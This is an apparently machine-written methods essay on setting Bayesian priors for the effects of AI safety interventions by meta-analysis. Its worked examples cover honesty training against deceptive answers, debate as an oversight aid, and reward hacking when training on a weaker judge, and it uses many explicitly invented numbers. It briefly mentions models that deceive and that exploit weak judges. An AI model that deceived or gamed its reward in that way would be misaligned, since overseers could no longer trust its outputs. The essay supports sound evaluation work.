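# Setting priors for the effects of AI safety interventions from earlier studies

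## What a prior for an intervention's effect is, and why one is needed

An AI safety intervention is a change to an AI system, or to how people use it, that is meant to reduce the harm the system does. It can be a training method, a filter on outputs, an instruction in the prompt or a warning to users. A prior for the intervention's effect is a probability distribution for the size of that effect on a particular model, written down before anyone looks at that model's test results. One way to obtain a prior is to statistically pool the results of earlier studies of similar interventions, a method called meta-analysis.

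Suppose a team has run one test of a training method meant to reduce deceptive answers. The model answered 50 of 100 questions deceptively without the method and 27 of 100 with it. The next model arrives in two months, and the team must forecast the method's effect on that model to decide whether to rely on the method or spend the time on something else. A forecast that deception will again fall from 50% to 27% is probably too optimistic.

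Real results of this kind vary a lot. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports the same two percentages as the team's, 50% and 27%, for a method that shifts a model's internal activations toward honesty whenever a detector predicts deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one form of honesty training lowered the deception rate from 51% to 40%, while a second form lowered it by an amount that chance could explain. In *Trilemma* (2026), adding a paragraph to the prompt that asked for honesty had essentially no effect. 28 agents made false claims with the paragraph and 30 without it. The same experiment also shows how noisy such counts can be. One model accounted for 10 of the agents that disclosed confidential information, but when the experimenters re-ran that model, about 3 agents in 20 did so on average.

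### The effect, the estimate and the chance error

The *intervention effect* is the change an intervention causes in a measured unsafe behaviour, signed so that positive means safer. A convenient scale is the *log odds ratio*, the natural logarithm of the odds of unsafe behaviour without the intervention divided by the odds with it. The team's model had odds of 50 to 50 without the method and 27 to 73 with it. The ratio of these odds is 2.7, and its logarithm is 0.99, or about 1.0.

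That 1.0 is an *estimate* of the effect, and another 100 questions would have given a somewhat different number. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error. For a log odds ratio, it is approximately the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts (50, 50, 27 and 73), which is 0.30 here.

The *Z-statistic* is the estimate divided by its standard error, which here is 3.3. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because an intervention with no effect would produce a value that extreme in only 5% of tests. The team's result is well above this threshold, but the test only addresses whether the effect is zero, and the team wants to know how big it is. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.4 to 1.6. For a model that deceives half the time, this means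 the method would reduce the deception rate to between 40% and 17%.

The result is less clear for the honesty training that reduced deception from 51% to 40%. Its effect is about 0.45 on the log odds scale. The 95% interval around the 51% runs from 44% to 58%. If the 40% is about equally uncertain, the standard error is roughly 0.2 and Z is about 2.2.

### Combining a prior with a test

Suppose that the team, before its test, had looked at earlier studies of similar methods and settled on a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 (invented numbers again). This is the *prior*. The *posterior* is the distribution that results from combining it with the test. When the prior and the chance error are both normal, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average, in which each number gets a weight of one over its variance, the variance being the square of the standard deviation or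 standard error:

posterior mean = (prior mean × prior weight + estimate × estimate weight) ÷ (prior weight + estimate weight)

posterior variance = 1 ÷ (prior weight + estimate weight)

In the team's case both weights are 1/0.09, or 11.1, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0.5 and 1.0, at 0.75. The posterior standard deviation is the square root of 1/22.2, or 0.21. The team should expect the method to reduce a 50% deception rate to about 32%, rather than the 27% that an effect of 1.0 would give.

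Statisticians call this pull toward the prior mean *shrinkage*, and it is stronger when the test is noisier. With 25 questions per condition and about the same proportions, the standard error would double to 0.6 and the posterior mean would drop to 0.6. With 400 questions per condition, the posterior mean would be 0.9. A team with a very large test barely needs a prior to know what its method did to the particular model it tested.

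The 0.75 describes the effect on the model that the team tested. A different model may respond differently, so a forecast for it has to be wider, but one test can't show how much wider. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024) explains that a single study doesn't reveal how much effects vary between studies, so treating its effect as the general one understates the uncertainty. Evidence from other studies can fix this, but asking the same model more questions does not.

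### Three places to get a prior

The simplest option is a vague default, a prior so wide that it has almost no influence on the result. With a flat prior, the posterior mean equals the estimate. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which sets out a Bayesian way of scoring language models, starts from a uniform prior on the grounds that it is conservative and reproducible, and leaves priors from past runs or from experts to future work. A uniform prior seems defensible for a model's success rate, which must lie between 0 and 100%, but it is much harder to defend for an intervention effect. Under a flat prior on the log odds ratio, an effect of 10, which is a 22,000-fold fall in the odds of deception, is as plausible as an effect of 0.1.

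Noise makes estimates too large in magnitude on average. The exaggeration is worse among significant estimates, because a weak effect reaches significance only when noise happens to inflate the estimate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), van Zwet, Schwab and Senn measured it using the results of 23,747 randomised medical trials. They estimated that the median trial had a power of 13%, meaning a 13% chance of reaching significance given the true effect. An estimate that was only just significant typically overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.7. A safety team that tries ten methods and carries forward the one with the best result has the same problem, even if it publishes nothing.

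Expert judgement, the next option, is quick and works even where no studies exist. But outsiders cannot easily check where the numbers came from, and experts can be badly wrong. In July 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The result surprised the expert forecasters, the developers and METR itself, according to the blog post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*.

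*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) tested whether a language model could stand in for the expert in setting priors for the coefficients of regressions on small samples. Compared with the best conventional prior, centring the prior on the language model's guesses clearly helped on one of four benchmarks, helped marginally on two and did harm on the fourth. The language model's stated uncertainty was unreliable. When Zou and Liu estimated the prior's width from the data instead, the harm from a wrong centre fell to a quarter of what it was under a fixed width. This evidence is mixed and comes from a different problem, but it suggests trusting a judge's best guess more than the judge's stated confidence.

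The remaining option is to set both the centre and the width of the prior from earlier studies, using data that anyone can inspect. Companies that run A/B tests, in which random halves of their users see different versions of a product, already do this. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains that when a prior is fitted to past experiments, the effect sizes in those experiments determine the amount of shrinkage, rather than the analyst.

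Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, argue that knowing only which field a study belongs to is already a lot of information. They reject the common objection that a researcher's own study is unique and so no earlier study is relevant. They fitted priors to 86 replications of psychology experiments and to 178 phase 3 drug trials. For a result that just reaches significance (Z = 1.96), the estimate should be divided by 1.7 under the psychology prior, but by only 1.15 under the drug-trial prior. The probability that the true effect has the opposite sign to the estimate is about 9% in psychology and 3% in the drug trials. A safety researcher with such a result would need to know which of these fields safety evaluations resemble, and this is not obvious.

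### What makes earlier studies hard to use

Besides the work of collecting the studies, one difficulty is that their true effects differ, so their estimates vary by more than chance. Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026), in *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, give four estimates from economics of how much pay-transparency laws change the gender pay gap: −27.2%, −13.0%, 0.0% and −18.8%. The standard errors are too small to explain that spread. Ganong and colleagues put the average effect at −11.6% and the standard deviation of the true effects at 7.6 points. They then apply the updating rule to the last of the four, a new estimate for a British law with a standard error of 8.1 points, which shrinks it from −18.8% to −14.9%.

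The effects of safety interventions can vary even more, and can change sign. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes an intervention that worked in English across the models tested but backfired in Japanese on a Llama model. An average over such settings would poorly predict the effect in either language.

The other difficulty is that striking results are more likely to be published, so the studies a forecaster can read are not a fair sample of the studies that people ran. In four bodies of economic research, Ganong and colleagues found that correcting for this reduced the average effect to 12% to 21% of the simple average. Gelman, replying on his blog to a reader who wanted to build a prior from a meta-analysis, was more concerned about the choices in data processing and analysis within each published study than about missing studies. Both problems tend to make published effects too large,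 and a prior based on them without correction will overstate the effect too.

### Where the method comes from

A Bayesian estimate requires a prior, which is usually unknown. The idea of learning one from other cases goes back to the 1950s. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), the statistician Herbert Robbins considered the same kind of estimation problem occurring repeatedly, with the true values always drawn from the same unknown distribution. He showed that the earlier observations contain enough information to approximate the Bayesian estimate, even though nobody observes the true values.

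His simplest case concerns counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of rare events in a fixed period. The estimated underlying rate for a case with a count of *x* is (*x* + 1) times the number of cases with a count of *x* + 1, divided by the number with a count of *x*. If 40 factories had one accident last year and 12 had two (invented figures), the estimated rate for a factory with one accident is 2 × 12/40, or 0.6 a year. The formula contains no explicit prior because the counts from the other factories provide that information.

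Charles Stein reached a similar result by a different route. In 1961 he and his student Willard James proved that, for three or more normally distributed estimates with the same known chance error, a particular shrinkage formula has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes this result and illustrates it with 18 baseball players. Their batting averages over their first 45 or so attempts in 1970, shrunk toward the overall mean, predicted the rest of the season with 28% of the squared error of the raw averages.

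The guarantee applies only to the total error, however, and the estimate for an unusual individual can get worse. Roberto Clemente batted .400 at the start of the season. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .294, but he went on to hit .346 because he really was much better than the others. In the same way, a prior built from mediocre safety methods would lead us to underestimate an exceptional one.

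Carl Morris later worked out the version in which the true effects follow a normal distribution, and the analyst estimates its mean and spread from the data. The pay-transparency calculation uses his approach.

A second line of work, from medicine, concerns historical controls. Many trials in a disease area compare different drugs with the same placebo, so a new trial can borrow information from the placebo groups of the old ones. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes the usual method, which models the true placebo results of all the trials, old and new, as draws from one normal distribution and uses that distribution to derive a prior for the new placebo group. Often, trials borrow information only about the placebo group. In *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019), for instance, the prior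 on the treatment effect is only weakly informative. A prior for a safety intervention's effect uses much the same mathematics but is a bolder step, because it borrows information about the effect itself, which is the quantity in dispute.

All of this matured outside AI. There seems to be no established meta-analytic prior for any AI safety intervention, though one may exist, since the literature is growing fast. Pooled estimates do exist for neighbouring questions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, concerns how models affect people rather than how an intervention affects a model.

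The closest example is probably the reanalysis of METR's productivity trial. It had one AI study and no comparable ones, so it used the typical spread of true effects in collections of medical and economic trials. This hardly changed the estimate for METR's own study, but it made the general conclusion much weaker. The probability that AI tools slow developers down on average, across studies of this kind, came out between 66% and 79%, depending on the prior. The trial measured productivity rather than safety, and medical trials are a strange reference class for software developers. But the team with 50 and 27 deceptive answers is in much the same position, because it also has only one study and still needs an estimate of the spread between studies.

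## Defining the effect and collecting the earlier studies

Before the team with 50 and 27 deceptive answers can use earlier studies, it has to define exactly what it is forecasting. A full definition specifies the unsafe behaviour, the model, the comparison condition (what happens without the intervention) and the test. "Honesty training reduces deception" leaves most of these unspecified. A usable version would be "On model M, honesty training lowers the share of false answers to a fixed set of 200 questions, compared with the same model before the training."

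The choice of comparison condition can reverse the sign of an effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who work with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

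Debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, has the same problem. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with people judging claims about little-known technologies. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, a gain of 16 points. Other judges went through *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore only 9 points in final accuracy, but 19 points in the change from before to after. All three figures are correct, but they measure different effects, so a prior that mixes them would be meaningless.

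The description of the test should also say when in training it is run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In one version, a critic argued against each solution before the weaker model decided. The best accuracy during training was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Without the critic, accuracy fell after its peak because training increasingly rewarded wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted. A comparison later in training would therefore show a bigger effect than the 2.1-point difference between the peaks.

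### Choosing a scale

Percentage points work well as a scale when all the studies start from similar rates of unsafe behaviour. They work less well when starting rates differ, because a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. An intervention that lowers one model's rate from 30% to 15% can't lower another's by 15 points if it starts at 10%. The drop from 30% to 15% is a log odds ratio of 0.89, and the following table shows what that ratio means at different starting rates.

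| Unsafe answers without the intervention | With it | Fall in percentage points | Share of unsafe answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 11 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 29% | 21 | 42% |
| 30% | 15% | 15 | 50% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 5.6 | 56% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.2 | 58% |

Real data show the same distortion. The human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues gained 16 points, and one of the AI judges, Gemini 3 Flash, gained only 3. But Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0%, which removes almost half of its errors. As log odds ratios, the two gains are 0.66 and 0.59. (Gemini's gain was small enough to be chance, so this is a point about scales and says little about Gemini.)

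The last column of the table is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the intervention closes. This measure is easy to understand, but readers have to check what counts as perfect. Kenton and colleagues report the effect of debate training both as 2 points and as 45% of a gap closed, which sounds much larger. They set the top of the gap at 77.3%, the accuracy of a model trained with access to the correct answers. Measured against 100% accuracy, the same result closes 8% of the gap, and its log odds ratio is 0.11.

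The log odds ratio is a sensible default for pooling because it has no floor or ceiling, but an intervention may not shift the log odds equally at every starting rate. For example, a filter that blocks half of all unsafe answers, whatever the model, has a log odds ratio of 2.4 for a model that starts at 90% unsafe answers and 0.75 for one that starts at 10%. The share removed is therefore the better scale for this filter. Whichever scale the analyst pools on, they should convert the final forecast to percentage points at the new model's starting rate, because the decision depends on how many unsafe answers remain.

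The conversion from counts works as it did for the team's own test. In an invented study, 60 of 200 answers were unsafe without the intervention and 30 of 200 with it:

- log odds ratio: ln((60 ÷ 140) ÷ (30 ÷ 170)) = 0.89
- standard error: √(1/60 + 1/140 + 1/30 + 1/170) = 0.25

If one of the four counts is zero, the formula is undefined, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count. With small samples, the result then depends heavily on that arbitrary 0.5.

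### Why the standard error is usually too small

The 0.25 is correct if all 400 answers are independent, the grader makes no mistakes and nothing else varies by chance. Evaluations of language models rarely meet these conditions.

Often the prompts are related. Suppose the 200 prompts in each condition are really 20 requests in ten wordings each. A model that refuses one wording will often refuse the other nine, so these answers carry less information than 200 unrelated ones. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a group and *r* is the correlation between answers within a group. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, the variance goes up by a factor of 2.8 and the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.42. (If both conditions use the same prompts, some of this variation cancels, but working out how much takes the answer-by-answer data.)

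Studies with human judges can also include repeated observations from the same person. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions from only 68 people. Carro and colleagues avoided this in their basic debate condition by giving each person a single debate.

Training also adds random variation, because two runs with the same method and data produce somewhat different models. A study with one run can't measure this variation. If the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the standard error becomes √(0.25² + 0.3²), or 0.39. Using more prompts would shrink only the first term.

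Then there is the grader, which is often another AI model. Suppose people relabel a sample of the answers and find that the grader catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The true unsafe rate is then

(flagged rate − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05)

and the 30% and 15% of the invented study turn into 29.4% and 11.8%. The log odds ratio rises to 1.14 and its standard error to 0.34, or more if the 90% and 5% are themselves uncertain. So the grader's mistakes had made the effect look both smaller and better measured than it was.

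That correction is valid only if the grader makes the same mistakes in both conditions, which fails if the intervention changes how the model phrases things. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from tests of defences meant to keep a model safe after someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. One of its measures counts harm-related words, so a polite refusal containing "address", "harmful" and "illegal" gets 30 points for harm, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words gets none. On this measure, a model can seem to become safer when it stops refusing, and no formula for the standard error would reveal the problem.

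### Which studies belong together

Pooling requires the analyst to judge that the studies are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any results, there is no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. The true effects can still differ. This judgement justifies Robbins's assumption of one common distribution, which Ganong and colleagues regard mainly as a way to forecast the next case.

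An analyst can check whether she considers the studies exchangeable by asking, before reading the results, whether she would bet on some showing larger effects than others. If she would bet that honesty training works better on large models than on small ones, she doesn't consider the two groups exchangeable. She can separate them, or keep them together and use model size as a predictor.

The researcher has to make this judgement herself, because it can't be calculated from the estimates. One case in Ganong and colleagues concerns air pollution and house prices. Three earlier studies had put the elasticity (the percentage change in prices for a 1% rise in pollution) at −0.27, −0.60 and −0.37, and a new study by Sager and Singer put it at −1.44. Sager and Singer believed that the earlier methods were biased, so Ganong and colleagues used the old estimates only to check whether the new one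 could have come from the same distribution, which it almost certainly could not. In the pay-transparency case, the researchers considered the earlier studies relevant, so they shrank the new estimate toward the average. The numbers have the same form in both cases, and they were treated differently only because of what the researchers believed about the earlier studies.

A wide reference class gives more studies but a less relevant average. Vaccaro and colleagues included almost any task that people do with generative AI, and about 93% of the variation among their results reflected real differences between the effects rather than chance. They warn against inferring much about any particular application from such an average. A narrow class, such as three tests of the same honesty training on similar models, gives a relevant average but too few studies for a good estimate of the between-study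 standard deviation, τ. A reasonable compromise is to take the average from the narrow class and the spread from a wider one, much as the reanalysis of METR's trial took its spread from medicine and economics.

Whatever the class, the analyst should write down the rules for inclusion before reading the results, or she may find reasons to drop studies she dislikes. Vaccaro and colleagues registered their rules in advance, and AI agents then applied them to 15,495 records, which left the 420 papers. One rule admitted only peer-reviewed work. A safety forecaster probably shouldn't copy that rule, because so much of the safety literature circulates as preprints.

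### Several results from one paper

A single paper often tests an intervention on several models or with several prompts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report the effect of debate for five pairs of models. For one pair they also tried a simpler prompt, and the gain was 7.3 points instead of 14.0. Counting these six results as independent studies would exaggerate the evidence, since the same team designed the protocol, chose the tasks and wrote the prompts for all of them.

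Vaccaro and colleagues deal with this by using a *three-level model*, which splits each estimate into four parts:

estimate = average effect + deviation of the experiment + deviation of the result within its experiment + chance error

All the results from one experiment share the same second term. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between experiments and 0.1 between results within an experiment, and each result has a standard error of 0.25. The variance around the average effect is then 0.16 for an experiment with one result and 0.10 for the mean of an experiment with ten. The experiment with ten results therefore gets about 1.7 times the weight, whereas an analysis that treated all results as independent would give it ten times the weight.

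Chance errors can also be correlated, for instance when two methods share a control group. In the 60-and-30 study, the control group accounts for 0.024 of the total variance of 0.063. If a second method had the same result against the same control group, the chance errors of the two estimates would have a correlation of 0.38. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for this by clustering their standard errors by experiment. Four or five papers provide too little data to estimate all these quantities, so it is simpler to average the results within each paper, or to choose one result per paper by a rule fixed in advance.

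Separate papers can overlap as well. At least six papers on debate between 2022 and 2024 used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. If debate suits questions of that kind, all six will overstate how well it works elsewhere. For *k* papers whose results have a correlation of *r*, the average is only as precise as the average of *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Six papers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent papers. Nobody knows the real correlation, but papers that share both a benchmark and a model should clearly get less weight than the same number of independent papers.

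### What alignment papers report

The earlier studies are poorly verified and poorly reported. In the pilot study *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its central claim (the 95% interval for the share of papers that cite one is 0 to 28%). Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but only one met the standard for complete reporting and only one met the standard for transparency.

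Navaie coded the papers with no second coder to check the work, and a larger study with two coders is under way. The zero is also less serious for new papers, which can hardly cite replications that nobody has had time to do. Still, a forecaster should assume that most published estimates come from a team testing its own method.

Akram and colleagues report that their defence study used ten harmful prompts and one training run per configuration. After the attack, the model with one defence still refused 5 of the 10 prompts, and the model with two defences combined refused 2. That is a log odds ratio of 1.39 with a standard error of 1.0. In a meta-analysis, this result would get about a sixteenth of the weight of the 60-and-30 study if chance were the only source of variation.

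When they retrained and retested the combined defence with identical settings, the model refused 4 of the 10 prompts instead of 2. Random sampling of the answers could easily produce a gap of two refusals, so we can't tell from the rerun how much the training itself contributed. Because the experiment had no undefended model, it could inform a prior for the difference between two defences, but not for the effect of a defence compared with no defence, which is the prior most people would want.

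Akram and colleagues state all these limits, which makes their study easier to use than many others. When a paper gives only percentages, the forecaster has to reconstruct the counts, and should also record the number of distinct prompts and training runs and anything known about the grader's error rate.

### An example: debate as an aid to a judge

Debate is a good intervention to practise on because several teams have tested it recently. In the table, a wrong answer counts as the unsafe behaviour, so a positive log odds ratio means fewer errors with debate. The log odds ratios were calculated from the published percentages.

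| Study | Judge | Task | Debate compared with | Result, debate first | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | COVID-19 claims | Consultancy, side assigned | 70.1% correct against 60.0% | 0.45 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claims about little-known technologies | Same judges before the debate | 57.6% correct against 41.3% | 0.66 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Same | Consultancy, side assigned | 57.6% correct against 48.8% | 0.36 |
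| Carro and colleagues | AI: Gemini 3 Flash | Same | Same judge before the debate | 96.0% correct against 92.9% | 0.59 |
| Carro and colleagues | AI: Gemma-3-4B | Same | Same judge before the debate | 47.5% correct against 72.3% | −1.06 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Code and logic puzzles | Consultancy, adviser defends its own answer | Gains of 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs, none for two | Needs the full counts |
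| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI model | Maths | Training without a critic | Trained model's best accuracy 74.7% against 72.6% | 0.11 |

Averaging the last column would be close to useless because the 0.11 measures how good a model became after training, while most of the other rows measure how often a judge was right. Elasky and colleagues report gains in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Converting those gains into a log odds ratio requires the underlying counts.

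The consultancy baselines also differ. Rahman and colleagues assigned the adviser a side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, which accounts for part of debate's advantage over it. Debate's log odds ratio is 0.45 against consultancy but 0.31 against the judges' own first answers, which were right 63.2% of the time. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the adviser defended an answer it had produced itself, which seems a fairer comparison. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) rejects judge accuracy against consultancy as a measure. It proposes comparing how strongly the judge believes a truthful AI with how strongly the judge believes a lying one.

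The judge matters at least as much. Debate helped human judges in both studies, but for AI judges Carro and colleagues found effects ranging from a modest gain to a collapse. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They found this pattern in just five pairs of models and present it as a hypothesis. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) systematically varied the strength of debaters and judges, and it also suggests that the gap between them is important. Someone who had read these papers would expect different effects for people and for small AI models, so the two groups aren't exchangeable.

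The older experiments are mostly of historical interest because the debaters were people or much weaker models. Carro and colleagues summarise the results. Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When everyone saw the same information, judges with debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question directly. A forecaster whose judges will see all the evidence should probably leave out the hidden-text experiments.

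Suppose, finally, that the forecaster wants to know how much debate would help people compared with their own first answers. Only two studies in this literature fit, both recent, with log odds ratios of 0.31 and 0.66. They are not fully comparable, because in one of them Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which left more errors for debate to correct.

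## From a hierarchical model of past studies to a prior

A forecast for a new case needs estimates of the average effect and of how much the effect varies from study to study. Two studies of debate give a rough average but almost no information about the variation. With a few more studies, a forecaster can estimate both using a *hierarchical model*, which has one layer for the chance error within each study and another for the real differences between studies.

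Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, set out the standard version, which assumes a normal distribution in each layer:

- a study's estimate is normal around that study's true effect, with a standard deviation equal to its standard error, *s*
- the true effects are normal around the average effect, μ, with a standard deviation of τ

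An estimate therefore misses μ for two reasons. The true effect in that study differs from μ, and chance error comes on top. The two are independent, so their variances add up to *s*² + τ². As in the combination of a prior with a test, the most precise average gives each estimate a weight of one over its variance:

weight = 1 ÷ (*s*² + τ²)

μ = sum of (weight × estimate) ÷ sum of weights

standard error of μ = 1 ÷ √(sum of weights)

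The τ² in the weight stops large studies from dominating. If τ is zero, a study with a standard error of 0.1 gets 25 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.5. If τ is 0.5, it gets only about twice the weight, because even a perfectly precise study measures only one draw from a wide range of true effects.

The prior for a new case follows in one more step. The new case's true effect is μ plus a deviation of its own, which has variance τ². The forecaster also doesn't know μ exactly, and the variance of that error is the squared standard error of μ. So:

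variance of the predictive prior = τ² + (standard error of μ)²

Biostatisticians call this a *meta-analytic-predictive prior*. As studies accumulate, only the second term shrinks toward zero. A forecaster with a thousand earlier studies would know μ almost perfectly but still be unsure of the effect on the next model.

The model treats the standard errors as known and the chance errors as normal. Both approximations are poor for a test with ten prompts. The software described in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* can avoid the problem by working from the raw counts.

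### Six invented studies

Suppose a forecaster has found six studies of honesty training, each with a log odds ratio for deceptive answers (all the numbers are invented).

| Study | Estimate | Standard error | Share of weight if τ = 0 | Share of weight if τ = 0.31 | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 0.50 | 4% | 9% | 0.96 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.40 | 6% | 12% | 0.91 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.25 | 16% | 20% | 0.86 |
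| D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% | 23% | 0.65 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.15 | 44% | 26% | 0.39 |
| F | 1.30 | 0.45 | 5% | 10% | 0.95 |

The forecaster needs τ before she can calculate the weights. The most familiar method comes from a 1986 paper by the statisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird, and it starts by pretending that τ is zero:

1. Weight each estimate by 1/*s*². The weights add up to 100.6 and the weighted average is 0.61.
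2. For each study, square the distance between its estimate and 0.61 and multiply by the weight. The sum, which statisticians call *Q*, is 11.97.
3. Compare *Q* with its expected value if τ really were zero, which is the number of studies minus one, or 5. The excess is 6.97.
4. Divide the excess by the sum of the weights minus (the sum of the squared weights ÷ the sum of the weights), which is 71.5 here. The result, 0.0975, is the estimate of τ².

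So τ is 0.31. With the new weights, μ is 0.79 and its standard error is 0.18. The predictive prior has a variance of 0.0975 + 0.0313, so its standard deviation is 0.36.

For a new model that deceives half the time, a prior with mean 0.79 and standard deviation 0.36 implies that the training will probably reduce the deception rate to about 31%. The 95% interval for the effect is wide, even though the effects in all six studies were in the same direction. It runs from 0.08 to 1.49, which corresponds to deception rates between 48% and 18%.

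Moving from τ = 0 to τ = 0.31 also raised the average from 0.61 to 0.79, because Study E, which is the most precise and has the smallest effect, lost much of its weight. If τ were very large, all six studies would count equally and the average would be 0.93. The noisiest studies have the largest effects, which is a common sign of selective publication. The prior is not corrected for this, so its average of 0.79 is probably too high.

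The last column of the table gives each study's estimate after shrinkage toward μ. These estimates are useful if the forecaster cares about one of the models already tested. For a new model, she needs the predictive prior.

### How much the earlier studies are worth

One way to judge a prior is to ask how large a test would provide the same information. The team's test from the beginning, with 100 questions per condition, had a standard error of 0.30. If τ were zero, the six studies together would provide as much information as a test with about 900 questions per condition. With τ at 0.31, the predictive prior is equivalent to a test with only about 70. Even an unlimited number of such studies would be equivalent to no more than 93, because the prior's variance would still include τ².

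Medical researchers have planned trials on this basis. The same software paper describes a trial of secukinumab, a drug for a form of spinal arthritis, whose designers had data from eight earlier trials with 513 patients on placebo. The share of placebo patients who improved ranged from 12% to 37% across those trials, and the designers summarised the data in a prior equivalent to about 43 patients. With this prior, the new trial needed only 6 patients on placebo, against 24 on the drug. It met its criterion for success, with 15 responders on the drug and 1 on placebo.

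Updating a meta-analytic-predictive prior with the new test gives the same result as a meta-analysis of the old studies and the new test together. A forecaster can therefore publish her prior in advance without changing the final result. But she needs a fully Bayesian version of the prior, in which τ is uncertain too. The values 0.79 and 0.36 come from treating τ as known exactly.

### Six studies hardly pin down τ

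A simpler way to estimate τ is to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the six estimates, treating the variation that chance does not explain as real. The difference is 0.149 − 0.123 = 0.026, and its square root gives a τ of 0.16, about half the earlier figure. Dividing by five instead of six when calculating the variance, as is usual for small samples, raises τ to 0.24, so three reasonable methods give different values of τ from the same data.

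The six estimates don't justify much confidence in any particular value of τ. They are about half as likely under a τ of 0.6 as under a τ of 0.3, and about a fifth as likely under a τ of zero. A point estimate of τ leaves out this uncertainty, and an estimate of zero is the worst case because the predictive prior then includes no variation between studies.

The remedy is to put a prior on τ as well. Röver and colleagues recommend a *weakly informative* prior, which rules out absurd values and otherwise leaves τ to be estimated from the data. It should be roughly flat near zero, so that small values are about equally likely, and then decline steadily. The half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero, has this shape. So do the half-*t* and half-Cauchy distributions, which put more probability on large values.

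Two conventional priors work badly. A flat prior on τ gives no usable answer with fewer than three studies, and with only a few more its answers tend to be far too cautious. The inverse-gamma distribution, a convenient textbook prior for a variance, often puts too much probability on very large differences and is sensitive to arbitrary settings.

To choose the scale of a half-normal prior for τ, the forecaster has to work out how much variation between settings a given τ implies. On the log odds scale, a τ of 1 means that the odds ratios at the two ends of the middle 95% of settings differ by a factor of about 50, which would be extreme for interventions similar enough to pool. For a τ of 0.5 the factor is about 7, which seems high but possible. A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 has a median of 0.34 and leaves a 5% chance that τ is above 1. This prior is common in medicine for effects on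 a logarithmic scale, and it seems a reasonable starting point for safety evaluations, though nobody has checked it against a large collection of such evaluations.

The computer then calculates μ and the predictive prior as above for every value of τ. It averages the results, giving more weight to values of τ that fit the data well and are plausible under the half-normal prior. The following table shows the outcome for the six studies. For the half-normal priors, the τ column gives the posterior median.

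| How the forecaster handles τ | τ | Mean of the predictive prior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple estimator, dividing by six | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Simple estimator, dividing by five | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
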